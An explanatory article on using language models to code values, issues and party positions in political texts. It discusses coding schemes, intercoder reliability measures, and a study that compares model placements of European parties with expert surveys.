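# Can language models reliably code values and priorities in political and policy texts?

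## What does it mean to code values and priorities in a text?

Content analysis is a method for turning texts into data. A researcher writes a set of labels and rules for applying them, and a reader then records which labels fit each passage. Researchers call this work coding, and the person or program that does it a coder. Political scientists code election manifestos to compare what parties promise, and they code speeches, news articles and policy documents to see which problems get attention and which ideals the speakers appeal to. For decades most coders were people trained in the subject. Many researchers now give the work to large language models, programs that learn from vast collections of text and can follow written instructions. How well the models do it depends on what a coder has to record and how the quality of coding is judged.

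### Value, priority and position

Many manifestos could include the line "We will strengthen the army to keep our country safe." A coder can record the value the line appeals to, in this case security. A value is a broad goal that guides choices across many situations. The coder can also record the issue that gets attention (defence) and the position on that issue (in favour of a stronger military).

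These labels vary independently. "We will shrink the army, because an arms race would put our country in danger" has the original value and issue but the opposite position. "We will strengthen the army so that other nations look up to us" has the original issue and position, but the value is now prestige.

Priority is the weight a text gives one value or issue relative to others, so it belongs to the text as a whole rather than to any single sentence. Researchers usually measure it by counting. For example, if 40 of a manifesto's 500 sentences concern defence, defence has a share of 8%. Whether a party talks most about what it cares about most is a separate question, discussed later. A text can take an extreme position on an issue it barely mentions, as when a manifesto calls for abolishing the army but spends only one line on it. Political scientists often call the attention a text gives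 an issue "saliency". *Positions and saliency of immigration in party manifestos* (Zobel and Lehmann, 2018) presents a dataset that records saliency separately from position.

### The manifesto categories

The standard scheme for coding issues and positions belongs to the Manifesto Project, a research group that collects and codes election programmes. David Robertson drew up the first version in the 1970s to study party competition in Britain, and from 1979 an international group of scholars extended it to other countries. The project's data cover more than 1,300 parties in 67 countries since 1945, and its text collection holds over 1.8 million coded statements in 38 languages.

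The coders are native speakers of the manifesto's language, usually political scientists (Merz, Regel and Lewandowski, *The Manifesto Corpus*, 2016). They begin by cutting the manifesto into quasi-sentences, units that each make one statement and never run past a full stop. *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002) splits "We will cut taxes and reduce our military forces" into two quasi-sentences because it makes two statements. "Because we want freedom, we need strong military forces" also splits in two, since freedom and military strength are different goals.

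The coder then gives each quasi-sentence one of 56 categories, which fall into seven domains such as external relations, the economy and welfare. A statement that fits nowhere gets the code 000. Coders may choose only one category (some statements about European policy are an exception), so the handbook needs tie-breaking rules. For example, "We want more social security for workers" could go under labour groups or welfare state expansion. Coders choose welfare because specific policies take precedence over social groups. The reverse applies to farming, where everything goes under agriculture, even a promise of tax incentives for farmers. Coders read the whole paragraph first, because a neighbouring sentence can settle an ambiguous one, and they should code a statement's content, not its likely consequences.

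One of Volkens's training exercises shows what coding does to a text. A sentence from the 1983 manifesto of Britain's Liberal/SDP Alliance calls unemployment a scandal and lists the damage it does to careers, young people, national resources, industrial recovery and national unity, ending with crime. The handbook's solution splits the sentence into seven quasi-sentences and assigns them to six categories, including social harmony and law and order. Most readers would probably say the sentence is about unemployment, but the coded data count part of it as being about crime.

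Coding produces a list of shares, one for each category. Many categories come in opposing pairs, such as *Military: Positive* and *Military: Negative*, so their shares can be used to measure position as well as attention. If a manifesto of 1,000 quasi-sentences has 50 in the first and 10 in the second, defence takes up 6% of the text, and positive mentions exceed negative ones by four percentage points. Other categories, such as *Environmental Protection*, have no opposite, so their shares mix attention with support.

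The line about strengthening the army goes under *Military: Positive*. Its appeal to safety leaves no trace.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Recording that appeal requires a scheme built around values. The most widely cited one comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in 1992 defined basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles for people or groups. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided his original ten values into 19 and tested the new list with questionnaires from 6,059 people in ten countries. The values form a circle, and the table lists them in order around it, so the last entry is next to the first.

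| Part of the circle | Values, in order |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction–thought (freedom to develop one's own ideas); self-direction–action (freedom to decide what one does); stimulation (excitement and novelty) |
| Between the two | Hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards); power–dominance (control over people); power–resources (control over wealth and other resources) |
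| Between the two | Face (keeping up one's public image) |
| Conservation | Security–personal (safety in one's own surroundings); security–societal (safety and stability in society at large); tradition; conformity–rules (obeying laws and obligations); conformity–interpersonal (not upsetting others) |
| Between the two | Humility (accepting one's small place in things) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence–caring (devotion to one's own group); benevolence–dependability (being someone the group can trust); universalism–concern (equality and justice for everyone); universalism–nature (protecting the environment); universalism–tolerance (accepting people who are different) |

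Neighbouring values are compatible, meaning one act can serve both, while values on opposite sides of the circle tend to conflict. For example, someone who defies an authority acts on self-direction, and perhaps on stimulation, but against conformity. The values may not be evenly spaced around the circle, so the value directly opposite is not always the one that conflicts most.

Schwartz compares the circle of values to the colour circle, since it is continuous and the theory divides it partly by convention. A coder who labels an appeal to tradition as conformity to rules therefore makes a smaller mistake than one who labels it as stimulation, which reverses its meaning. Finer distinctions can still reveal differences that a single "security" label would hide. Schwartz and colleagues cite research in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for societal security strongly predicted the view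 that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal security did not predict it.

People answered the questionnaires about themselves, but a coder must judge which goals a manifesto expresses from its wording alone. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) applied the 19 values to 74,231 sentences from manifestos and news articles in nine languages. Under its guidelines, coders prefer the value that the wording expresses most directly over one that a reader could only infer indirectly, although a sentence may carry more than one value when each is clearly there. Coders also mark whether the text presents the value as attained or as constrained. Suppose one party praises a policy for securing freedom and democracy, and another attacks it as a danger to the public. The first statement presents universalism as attained, and the second presents security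 as constrained. A coder who looked only for favourable mentions of security would miss the second.

The other framework researchers often use on political texts is moral foundations theory. It deals with more specific moral intuitions, such as those about care, fairness or loyalty, which people typically feel when they perceive a wrong.

### Codebooks, reliability and validity

Coders can't apply labels consistently from their names alone, so they work from a codebook that defines each label and says when to apply it, usually with examples. In the Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (2025), the entry for *Foreign Special Relationships: Positive* covers favourable mentions of countries with which the party's own country has a special tie. Its examples include former colonies for Britain and the rest of Scandinavia for Sweden. Without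 these examples, two careful coders could easily disagree about whether praise for India in a British manifesto counts. Kravets-Meinke, Schmid-Petri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative Large Language Models (gLLMs) in Content Analysis* that writing a codebook takes several rounds, because the gaps show only when people try to use it.

Good coding has to be both reliable and valid. Reliability is the degree to which repeated coding, by the same coder or different ones, gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which the coding captures the intended concept. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) explains both using an account of measurement from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. In this account, a researcher starts with a broad idea such as "security", which means different things to different people,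 chooses one definition for the study, and turns it into coding rules. The coding is valid if the rules match that definition and reliable if different people using the rules assign the same labels.

A coder can be consistent and still be wrong. A program that records an appeal to security whenever the word "security" occurs will produce the same labels on every run. But it will mark "The security minister resigned on Tuesday", which appeals to no value, and miss "No family should lie awake listening for burglars", which does appeal to security. A language model that returns the same label every time may be making this sort of mistake too, and so may a team of people who all misread the codebook in the same way. According to Nakamura and colleagues, mechanical rules are easy to replicate but typically lose validity, while rules that leave more to the reader's judgement capture the concept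 better but produce more disagreement.

### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure of reliability is the percentage of passages on which two coders give the same label, but it overstates reliability when the label is rare. Suppose two coders go through 100 sentences looking for appeals to tradition. Both mark the same 6 sentences, and each marks 4 more that the other does not. They disagree on 8 sentences and agree on 92, so raw agreement is 92%. But neither coder marked 86 of those 92, and two coders who rarely mark anything will agree on most sentences however each of them defines tradition.

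Krippendorff's alpha takes account of this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is 8 in 100, or 0.08. Expected chance disagreement is calculated by pooling all 200 labels. Each coder marked 10 sentences as "present", so the pool holds 20 "present" labels and 180 "absent" labels. The probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool differ is 2 × 20 × 180 ÷ (200 × 199), or about 0.18. Alpha is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56. Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, and negative when they agree less than that.

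If the coders had the same 8 disagreements over a common label, which each applied to 50 of the 100 sentences, alpha would be 0.84. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' tests with real data, pairs of human coders agreed 90% of the time on whether a text dealt with commercial issues, but alpha was only 0.37. Alpha is also unstable in small samples. If one coder in the tradition example changed a single label to match the other's, alpha would rise from 0.56 to 0.63.

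Low agreement may result from a flawed codebook. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for another of their tasks, alpha among the same three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

Alpha treats all coders alike, but studies of language models more often score the model against one set of human labels, called the reference labels. A common score is macro-F1. For each category, one counts the hits (passages where both the model and the reference have the label), the false labels (only the model has it) and the missed labels (only the reference has it). The category's F1 is 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false labels + missed labels). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the categories' F1 scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

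Suppose 90 sentences have the reference label "economy" and 10 have the label "tradition". A model labels all 90 economy sentences correctly but only 2 of the 10 tradition sentences, and it labels the other 8 "economy". Its accuracy is 92%. Its F1 is 180 ÷ 188, or 0.96, for economy but 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33, for tradition, and its macro-F1 is about 0.65. A model also loses points on this score when it labels a sentence correctly but the reference label is wrong.

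### Prompting a model or training one

One way to automate coding is to prompt a general-purpose language model, which means giving it instructions in ordinary language. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues describe the usual parts of a prompt: a role for the model, the text to code, the categories with their definitions, and the form of the answer, such as a single 1 or 0. Zero-shot prompts contain only instructions, while few-shot prompts also include some coded examples, typically two to five. Their guide advises against pasting in the codebook as it is, because models handle a different layout better. It also recommends submitting one text at a time so that one text does not affect how the model codes the next. This method requires very little human coding beyond a validation set, a sample of human-coded texts for checking the model's labels.

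The older way is to train a supervised classifier, usually a small model, on labelled examples. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference between its predicted labels and the human coders' labels. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues say this usually requires 1,000 to 10,000 labelled texts. The classifier learns whatever patterns connect the texts with the labels, which can include the coders' habits and mistakes, and it doesn't need the codebook. If the researcher later redefines a category, people have to label examples again. With a prompted model, the researcher rewrites the definition and rechecks the results.

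In 2023 the Manifesto Project released manifestoberta, a classifier trained on 1.6 million coded quasi-sentences. One version classifies each statement alone, and another also uses the surrounding text, much as human coders do. Context helps with statements such as the project's example, "These principles are under threat", which could be about almost anything until one sees that the previous sentence concerns human rights. On nearly 200,000 statements from manifestos outside the training data, context raised accuracy from 57% to 64% and macro-F1 from 0.45 to 0.53. Macro-F1 was lower than accuracy in both versions, which suggests that the classifier does worse on rarer categories. When the context version's first prediction was wrong, its second or third was often right, and the human coder's category was among its top three predictions for 88% of all statements.

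Manifestoberta was tested on statements from manifestos that people had already split into quasi-sentences. A new manifesto has not been split, so a program that codes it from start to finish must also find the boundaries. *Strategies for political-statement segmentation* (2025) tests two approaches to this larger task. One trains models on coded manifestos to split and label raw text together, and the other prompts a general model.

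## How well do human experts agree with one another?

Manifestoberta's accuracy score counts any category that differs from the human coder's as an error. How fair this is depends on how often a second trained coder would have chosen the same category as the first.

### Retesting the manifesto coders

The Manifesto Project had nearly every manifesto coded only once, by a single coder, so its data alone can't show how well coders agree. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*. They gave trained coders sample texts for which the project already had an official "gold standard" coding, so they could compare the coders with one another and with the official coding.

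Benoit (2011), in *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides, describes an early report of these tests. The participants were coders whom the project itself had used. They worked online on a British and a New Zealand manifesto, with 17 people coding one text and 12 the other. The texts came already split into quasi-sentences, so the coders could only disagree about categories. Even so, reliability was low. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*, put the experiment's scores at typically 0.3 to 0.5. (Two of them, Benoit and Laver, had also run it.)

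A passage from the New Zealand text shows how coders who know the rules can still disagree. It makes four statements about unemployment: that people without jobs are a waste of productive effort, that the National Party supports full employment, that it supports the dignity of labour, and that it won't accept unemployment as a balancing factor in running the economy. The official coding puts the first under productivity, the second under economic goals and the last two under labour groups. A coder could reasonably put the last statement under economic goals, since it more or less repeats the promise of full employment, but the test would mark that as a mistake.

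Mikhaylov and colleagues estimated how often coders put statements from one category into each of the others. They called misclassification "a serious and systemic problem" and recommended a much simpler scheme. But a project that redesigns its categories has trouble staying compatible with its older data, as Benoit points out in his slides.

The errors also affect the measures that researchers build from the categories. The project's best-known index subtracts the share of left-wing statements from the share of right-wing ones. In one test, the official coding gave a score of 25.2, but the median coder scored about 6, so half the coders scored at least 19 points too low. Random errors would have scattered the scores on both sides of 25.

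Coders also disagree about how to split a text. When they divided a training text into quasi-sentences, their totals ranged from roughly 120 to 220, with a standard deviation of 19.

The project published its own reliability figure, which according to Benoit was the correlation between a coder's category percentages on a training text and those in the official coding. This is an easier test than agreement on individual sentences, because two coders can each assign 10% of a text to defence without choosing the same sentences.

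The project's defenders dispute how bad the problem is. In *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, McDonald and Budge argue that the party estimates have proved robust and valid in many applications. They say that one of the two earlier assessments of random error in the data strongly overstates reliability and the other understates it. Budge helped build the data set, but the argument doesn't depend on his involvement. McDonald and Budge defend estimates for whole manifestos, which can be useful even when many of the individual labels behind them are doubtful.

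### Sixty-six experts and nineteen values

In ValuesML, the corpus labelled with Schwartz's 19 values, most texts were coded twice, and a further expert then settled the differences. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the project from May 2023 to April 2024 and recruited 66 coders who had done research on values and were highly proficient in one of nine languages. They coded 2,648 texts, of which 2,354 were news articles and 294 were excerpts from the manifestos of 70 parties.

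The leader of each language team chose news articles that seemed likely to express values, rather than sampling at random, because ordinary news includes many market reports and sports results that express none.

Coders first studied a guide to the theory, then practised on flashcards that progressed from clear sentences to ones with several plausible values. Next, they all coded the same speech, Ursula von der Leyen's 2022 State of the Union address, and discussed the results within their teams. During the main coding, team leaders took hard cases to a weekly meeting and added the decisions to the guidelines. Of the texts, 82% had two expert coders and 12% had only one.

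After all this preparation, alpha was 0.486. Scharfbillig and colleagues give 0.667 as a commonly cited threshold.

| Language | Coders | Alpha, 19 values | Alpha, 10 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 5 | 0.680 | 0.696 |
| French | 6 | 0.656 | 0.685 |
| Italian | 8 | 0.609 | 0.610 |
| Hebrew | 9 | 0.533 | 0.557 |
| Bulgarian | 5 | 0.473 | 0.495 |
| Turkish | 9 | 0.408 | 0.463 |
| Dutch | 4 | 0.380 | 0.411 |
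| English | 10 | 0.371 | 0.409 |
| German | 10 | 0.340 | 0.367 |
| All | 66 | 0.486 | 0.546 |

The last column merges closely related values, such as the two kinds of security, into Schwartz's original ten. Merging removes disagreements between these related values, but it raised alpha by only 0.06, so most of the disagreement is between values that are clearly distinct in Schwartz's theory.

For example, two experts disagreed on how to code a sentence in a text about rules for school bus drivers. The sentence was an argument that letting states focus on the tests that matter for safety will put more qualified drivers behind the wheel and get children to school. One expert marked the part about drivers and children as universalism–concern, the value of equality and justice for everyone. The other marked the whole sentence as societal security. Each reading has some support in the text.

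The alpha scores measure only how well experts agreed on which value a passage expresses once both had found one there. Scharfbillig and colleagues compared two coders' labels only where the passages they had marked overlapped by at least half. If one expert saw a value in a sentence and the other saw none, that disagreement didn't count toward the scores.

Curators, who were also experts on values, then produced the final labels. A label stood if two coders had independently given it to the same passage, and passages that nobody had marked counted as expressing no value. In all other cases, a curator followed the guidelines and earlier decisions to choose a label, adjust the boundaries of the passage or discard the label. The alpha of 0.486 measures the coders' agreement before this step. Curation makes the labels more consistent, but measuring the reliability of the final labels would require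 two sets of curators to work on the same texts separately.

Expertise seems to improve agreement only slightly. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite a study of Russian social media posts by Milkova, Rudnev and Okolskaya (2023) as finding that experts' alpha is typically about 0.10 higher than non-experts'. Scharfbillig and colleagues still chose experts because, they argue, experts' judgements follow the theory more closely. An agreement score can't confirm this, because it is a claim about validity.

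### Do the texts differ, or the teams?

The language teams differed most in how often they found a value. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports that 30% of the French and English sentences carry a value, compared with 86% of the Hebrew ones. If the teams applied the same standard, this would mean that sentences in Hebrew political writing are almost three times as likely to carry a value.

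Some of the gap may reflect real differences between the texts. National security made up 22% of the Hebrew news articles but only 6% of the French ones, and societal security is the most common value in the corpus. But even if every sentence in those extra security articles expressed a value, they would account for only about 11 of the 56 percentage points. The selection of articles could account for some of the rest. The Hebrew team rejected so many articles as irrelevant that the project had to fetch more, and the final Hebrew set may have been more value-laden as a result.

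The other explanation is that the teams had different thresholds for marking a value. Coders who look for values can find them even in very plain reporting. The German team, for instance, marked power–dominance in a sentence saying that a former politician would also be in the running for a post. A stricter team would have left the sentence unmarked. Yeste and Rosso attribute the gap to teams' different coding habits, while Scharfbillig and colleagues say that variation between the languages probably reflects both the texts and the coding.

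Because each team coded only its own language, the corpus can't separate the two explanations. Comparing how the teams coded the training speech could help, since every coder worked on it. If the Hebrew team marked far more of that speech than the French team did, the texts could not be the reason. Until someone makes that comparison, it is safer to assume that much of the gap comes from the teams. If so, a model trained or tested on these labels is being held to several different standards for what counts as expressing a value.

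### Why averages agree so much better

Expert surveys produce much higher figures. Specialists on a country's politics score each party on scales such as left to right, and researchers use the average score. To estimate how closely two such surveys would agree, Benoit and colleagues randomly split each country's experts in an existing survey into two groups and correlated the two groups' average scores. Over 1,000 repetitions, the correlation was typically around 0.90, and somewhat lower for decentralisation and environmental policy.

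Individual experts disagreed a lot when placing parties in the survey, as they did when coding sentences. On the survey's 20-point scales, the scores that different experts gave the same party had a median standard deviation of 3.3 points, so one expert might put a party at 8 and another at 14. Averaging hides this disagreement because one expert's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate.

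A standard result called the Spearman–Brown formula shows how strong the effect is. If single experts' scores correlate at r, and their errors are independent, then the averages of two groups of k experts correlate at

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The survey had a median of 16 experts per party, so each half had about eight. With eight experts in each half, we would expect a correlation of 0.90 between the halves even if individual experts agreed only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.53 between one expert and another.

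The formula also shows that 0.90 is slightly low as an upper bound on how well a model's scores can be expected to match the experts', which is how Benoit and colleagues use it. That figure is the correlation between two half-sized surveys, and two full-sized surveys, with 16 experts per party, would correlate at about 0.95. A model could therefore score above 0.90 against the full survey without this being a sign of error.

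Correlation is also a less strict measure of agreement than alpha. If one group of experts placed every party exactly two points further left than the other group did, the correlation would still be perfect. And averaging can't remove an error that all the experts share, such as an outdated impression of a party that has recently changed its positions.

Averaging many people's answers is a good way to find out where a party stands, and they needn't all be specialists. Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, gave political texts to large numbers of non-experts and got results comparable to those from expert readers. But a model's correlation of 0.90 with a survey doesn't show that it did better than the ValuesML coders, whose alpha was 0.486. The model's sentence labels should be compared with the agreement between individual coders, and its average scores with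 other averages.

### What does disagreement say about the standard?

If experts disagree this often, a model's score against their labels is hard to interpret. Researchers have offered three explanations for the disagreement, and each requires a different test of the model.

The simplest explanation for disagreement is that coders make mistakes. Mikhaylov and colleagues assume that each statement has a correct category, which coders sometimes miss. There is good evidence that mistakes cause some of the disagreement. For example, when Nakamura and colleagues rewrote an unclear codebook, agreement among the same people more than doubled.

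Mistakes in the reference labels distort a model's score. If 80% of the labels are correct, a model that made no mistakes would score only 80%. A model trained on the same coders' work could score higher by learning to repeat their mistakes. So if coder error is the main problem, experts should recheck the cases where the model and the reference labels differ, without knowing which label came from the model.

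In *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) show that a common routine for handling disagreement between coders can severely bias estimates. In this routine, researchers improve their coding until agreement reaches an arbitrary threshold, then settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily and ignore them. Hard cases are seldom spread evenly across a set of texts, so the way researchers settle them can bias a comparison between parties.

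*What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, a set of slides by Bisbee and Spirling (2025), covers when a language model's misclassifications matter in social science, when they don't, and how to correct for them. On this view, the same flawed labels may be good enough for one study but too inaccurate for another, so a single accuracy score isn't enough to decide whether to use a model.

Coders' own politics may also affect how they read a text. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Whose truth is it anyway?* with 2,000 people in the Netherlands in 2022 and another 2,000 in the United States in 2023. Participants read short statements by parties and said whether each party supported a policy, opposed it or had taken no stance. Some statements were explicit, such as a call for a tax on carbon emissions, while others were vague, such as a remark that carbon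 emissions policy should be "implemented differently", which could mean stricter or looser.

Almost everyone read the explicit statements correctly. When the statements were vague, 80 to 85% of the answers named a position that the wording did not contain. (The lower figure is for statements with the party's name hidden, a part of the experiment that a later section takes up.)

The participants' own ideology mattered much less. Overall, people far from a party politically were about as likely to read its statements correctly as people close to it. Vague statements produced small differences with no clear pattern. Dutch participants far from the party were correct about ten percentage points more often than those close to it. In the United States, when the researchers also accepted positions that a reader could reasonably infer, distant participants were correct about five points less often.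 Participants who knew more about politics tended to do better in the Netherlands and worse in the United States.

The paper's abstract says that ideology and knowledge "can interfere" with coding, but the results suggest that the main problem is vague wording. The participants were also survey volunteers, whereas professional coders have training and a codebook. Scharfbillig and colleagues found only weak and unsystematic links between their expert coders' personal values and the values those coders found in texts.

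Van der Velden and colleagues warn that coders who all lean the same way may agree with one another because they share a bias. Alpha will then be high, and agreement scores can't reveal the problem. A model that matched the majority of such a team would prove very little about its reliability. Researchers worried about this should record who the coders are and recruit them from across the political spectrum, so that they can check whether a model agrees equally well with coders on the left and on the right.

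The last explanation is that some texts have more than one defensible reading. Scharfbillig and colleagues argue that people disagree about values partly because values are hard to interpret, and that this disagreement shouldn't be treated purely as error. Van der Velden and colleagues likewise describe some disagreement as "valid", and prefer to model the range of views rather than erase it by majority vote.

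This view can become an excuse for a poor codebook. The French and German teams had the same guide and training, yet alpha was 0.656 for the French team and 0.340 for the German team, and it is hard to believe that German texts are that much more ambiguous. But where several readings are defensible, a single correct label is a bad test. Suppose the curators decided that the school bus sentence expresses societal security. A model that answered "universalism–concern" would then score no better on that sentence than one that answered "hedonism", even though one of the two experts also chose universalism–concern. A fairer test would keep every coder's label and check whether the model's answer is among those the experts gave, and whether its answers vary or have low confidence on sentences that divide the experts.

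## Can models place parties on policy issues as experts do?

Many studies need only a party's overall position on an issue, not a label for each of its sentences. This should be easier for a language model, because errors on individual passages can cancel out, as individual experts' errors do in a survey average. Benoit and colleagues, in a study published online in the *American Journal of Political Science*, asked whether models that read manifestos would place parties where experts do. As a yardstick, they estimated how closely two expert surveys would agree with each other.

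### Summarise, then score

The researchers used 235 manifestos in 21 languages, from 35 European elections between 1989 and 2019. They chose six issues that expert surveys had covered throughout that period: taxes versus public spending, social questions such as abortion and gay rights, immigration, European integration, the environment versus economic growth, and decentralisation (the transfer of power from national government to regions). The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main results come from a December 2024 run, and newer models have since replaced all three.

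Each of the three models first received a whole manifesto in its original language and summarized its content on one issue in 300 to 400 words of English. Each model then scored all three summaries, including the other two models' summaries, from 1 to 7. The prompt described every point on the scale. On European integration, for example, 1 meant support for much deeper political and economic union, and 7 meant leaving the EU or drastically reducing its influence. If a summary gave no clear position, the model was supposed to answer "NA".

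This produced nine scores for each issue in each manifesto. The researchers then repeated the scoring with a few-shot prompt, which added three sample summaries and experts' scores for those parties, and averaged all 18 scores. Adding the examples made almost no difference, so the sample expert scores can't explain why the models matched the experts.

The summaries made a difference. In a trial with 16 manifestos, the models also scored the full texts directly. They sometimes stopped following their instructions, and they answered "NA" much more often, with Claude's share rising from 5% to 46%. Where the models did give scores, GPT-4o's correlation with the experts was 0.52 without summaries and 0.79 with them, although Gemini's hardly changed.

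The table compares the models' average scores with the experts'. The middle column gives the correlation between two halves of an expert survey, which Benoit and colleagues treat as a ceiling.

| Issue | Models with experts | Experts with experts | Share of "NA" scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and spending | 0.87 | 0.88 | 8% |
| Social questions | 0.92 | 0.91 | 28% |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.88 | 31% |
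| European integration | 0.91 | 0.95 | 8% |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6% |
| Decentralisation | 0.49 | 0.78 | 11% |

On the first five issues, the models agreed with the experts about as well as one half of a survey agrees with the other. Positions that Benoit and colleagues calculated from the Manifesto Project's hand-coded categories had a lower correlation with the experts on every issue, at 0.57 for taxes and spending and 0.68 for social questions. One likely reason is that counting sentences measures how often a party mentions a policy but not how strongly it feels about it. The main run of the models cost about $1,100 and took three days, whereas the researchers estimate that hand coding the same manifestos would cost about $96,000.

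### Why decentralisation is different

Benoit and colleagues attribute the low correlation on decentralisation to what parties choose to publish. Almost every manifesto supports some transfer of power to the regions, but the experts place parties across the whole scale, presumably because they know how the parties behave. If nearly every manifesto belongs at 2 or 3 on a seven-point scale, the differences between them are too small for even an accurate model to reproduce the experts' ranking. In a summary of the study for the journal, Benoit and colleagues call the result "not a flaw in the method".

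The hand-coded data support this explanation. The Manifesto Project's coders found very few statements against decentralisation in the same manifestos. Positions based on their labels correlated with the experts' at only 0.31, so the human coders came no closer to the experts than the models did.

But there is also evidence that the models missed things. If we average the scores by scorer, so that each average covers the same three summaries, the three scorers' averages on decentralisation correlate at about 0.86. If we instead average by who wrote the summary, the correlations drop to between 0.50 and 0.69. A narrow range of positions can't explain that gap, since it affects both comparisons. The models evidently wrote noticeably different summaries of the same manifestos, so at least some summaries must have left out relevant passages or added things that weren't there.

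Scores based on Claude's summaries also came closer to the experts' than scores based on GPT-4o's, with correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.25. But the two figures don't cover the same set of manifestos, because 20% of the scores based on Claude's summaries were "NA", compared with 1% for GPT-4o's. Claude's summaries may have done better partly because the hardest manifestos went without a score, so the gap isn't clear evidence of a reading problem.

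The content of the manifestos probably accounts for most of the shortfall, but the models' summaries seem to have made it worse. To separate the two causes, researchers could ask country specialists to score the manifestos alone, setting aside what else they know about the parties. If the models' scores matched these scores much better than they match the survey, the shortfall would come from the manifestos.

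### When a manifesto is silent

The share of "NA" scores depended mainly on which model had written the summary. It was 21% for Claude's summaries, 16% for Gemini's and 9% for GPT-4o's. When a manifesto didn't mention an issue, Claude and Gemini tended to write only that. GPT-4o often also suggested a likely policy based on the party's general ideology, which gave the scoring model a position to score.

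Human experts must also choose whether to place a party on an issue. In one survey, 58 specialists answered questions about British parties, but only 29 placed the Welsh nationalist party, Plaid Cymru, on immigration. The other half may have thought the party had no policy on immigration, or they may not have known its position.

Whether a model should answer "NA" or guess depends on the study. A researcher who wants to know what parties promised voters should prefer a model that leaves gaps. One who needs a position for every party may accept an educated guess, but should report it as a guess. "NA" answers also make accuracy harder to compare, because skipping difficult texts can raise a model's correlation with the experts.

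### A test without experts

Benoit and colleagues also tested the method on coalition agreements, the documents in which governing parties set out their joint programme. No expert survey has scored these on the six issues, so the researchers relied on a prediction most theories of coalition bargaining make, that an agreement should fall between the partners' positions. If one partner wants moderate tax cuts and the other wants large ones, any policy outside that range would leave both worse off than a compromise would.

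For 23 agreements, the models' scores fell within the partners' range 64% of the time, compared with 38% for scores from hand coding. The models did better on five issues, and the largest gap was on the environment (78% versus 18%). Hand coding did better on decentralisation (61% versus 43%).

Given the sizes of these coalitions, random scores would pass this test a little under half the time. They would place the agreement within the range of the parties' positions a third of the time for two parties and half the time for three. The models did clearly better than this baseline, while hand coding did slightly worse. This is encouraging for the models, but the sample is small. On European integration, for instance, their lead amounts to about three agreements. Real coalitions also sometimes break the rule, for example when all the partners have promised something that turns out to be impossible.

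### Reading or remembering?

A model might also get the right answer without reading the manifesto properly. Language models learn from text that includes news and commentary about political parties, so a model that sees the name of Austria's FPÖ, a radical-right party, could give it a high score for restricting immigration based on its reputation alone.

In *Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 the names and countries of two European parties at a time, with no text from either, and asked which was more right-wing. A statistical model then turned the answers into a left–right scale. For parties in 2009, the results correlated at 0.78 with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, a standard source on European parties. They matched scores from hand-coded manifestos least well. Di Leo and colleagues conclude that the model captured reputation more than policy, and suggest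 that experts' judgements may have similar biases. Agreement with an expert survey is therefore not enough on its own to show that a model based its placements on the parties' texts.

Benoit and colleagues reply that the models had no access to the survey data sets during training, and they point out that their seven-point scale differs from the surveys' scales. At most, this shows that the models didn't copy exact survey scores. A model that has learned from newspapers that a party is hostile to immigration can place that party near 7 without survey data.

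Their argument from decentralisation is better. If the models had relied on reputation, they should have spread the parties across the scale as the experts did. Instead, they scored nearly all the parties as favouring decentralisation, in line with the manifestos. On this issue, the text clearly outweighed whatever the models had learned about the parties. The same may not hold for immigration or European integration, where the parties' reputations are better known and usually match their manifestos. When they match, a correct score doesn't show which one the model used.

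The researchers also put the question to three chatbots, and in a footnote they cite Gemini's answer that it would base its analysis on the manifesto and would not recall survey scores. This is weak evidence because a chatbot's description of its own workings is only more generated text, and the model has no record of what influenced a given score. The Gemini version that answered was also newer than the one that scored the manifestos. ChatGPT, by contrast, answered that it could not guarantee it would fully suppress what it knew about well-known parties.

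In their most direct test, they removed party names and abbreviations from GPT-4o's summaries and had GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99 overall, and at 0.95 or higher on each issue. The overall figure is somewhat inflated, because only 1,412 of the 2,298 summaries contained a name to remove, so at least 886 of the pairs compare two scores for an identical text. Still, with a correlation this high, the names can't have mattered much at the scoring stage.

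The bigger problem is that the test covered only the scoring. GPT-4o had written the summaries from complete manifestos that included the party names, so anything it recalled about a party could already have shaped the summary. This worry is realistic because GPT-4o's summaries were the ones that tended to fill gaps with guesses based on ideology.

A party may also be easy to recognise without its name. The researchers left country names in, and a party's mix of policies can be distinctive. In *Llama meets EU* (2024), researchers gave a Llama chat model statements by German parties and asked it to name the party. It was right about most of them, and when it was wrong, it tended to name a party with similar politics.

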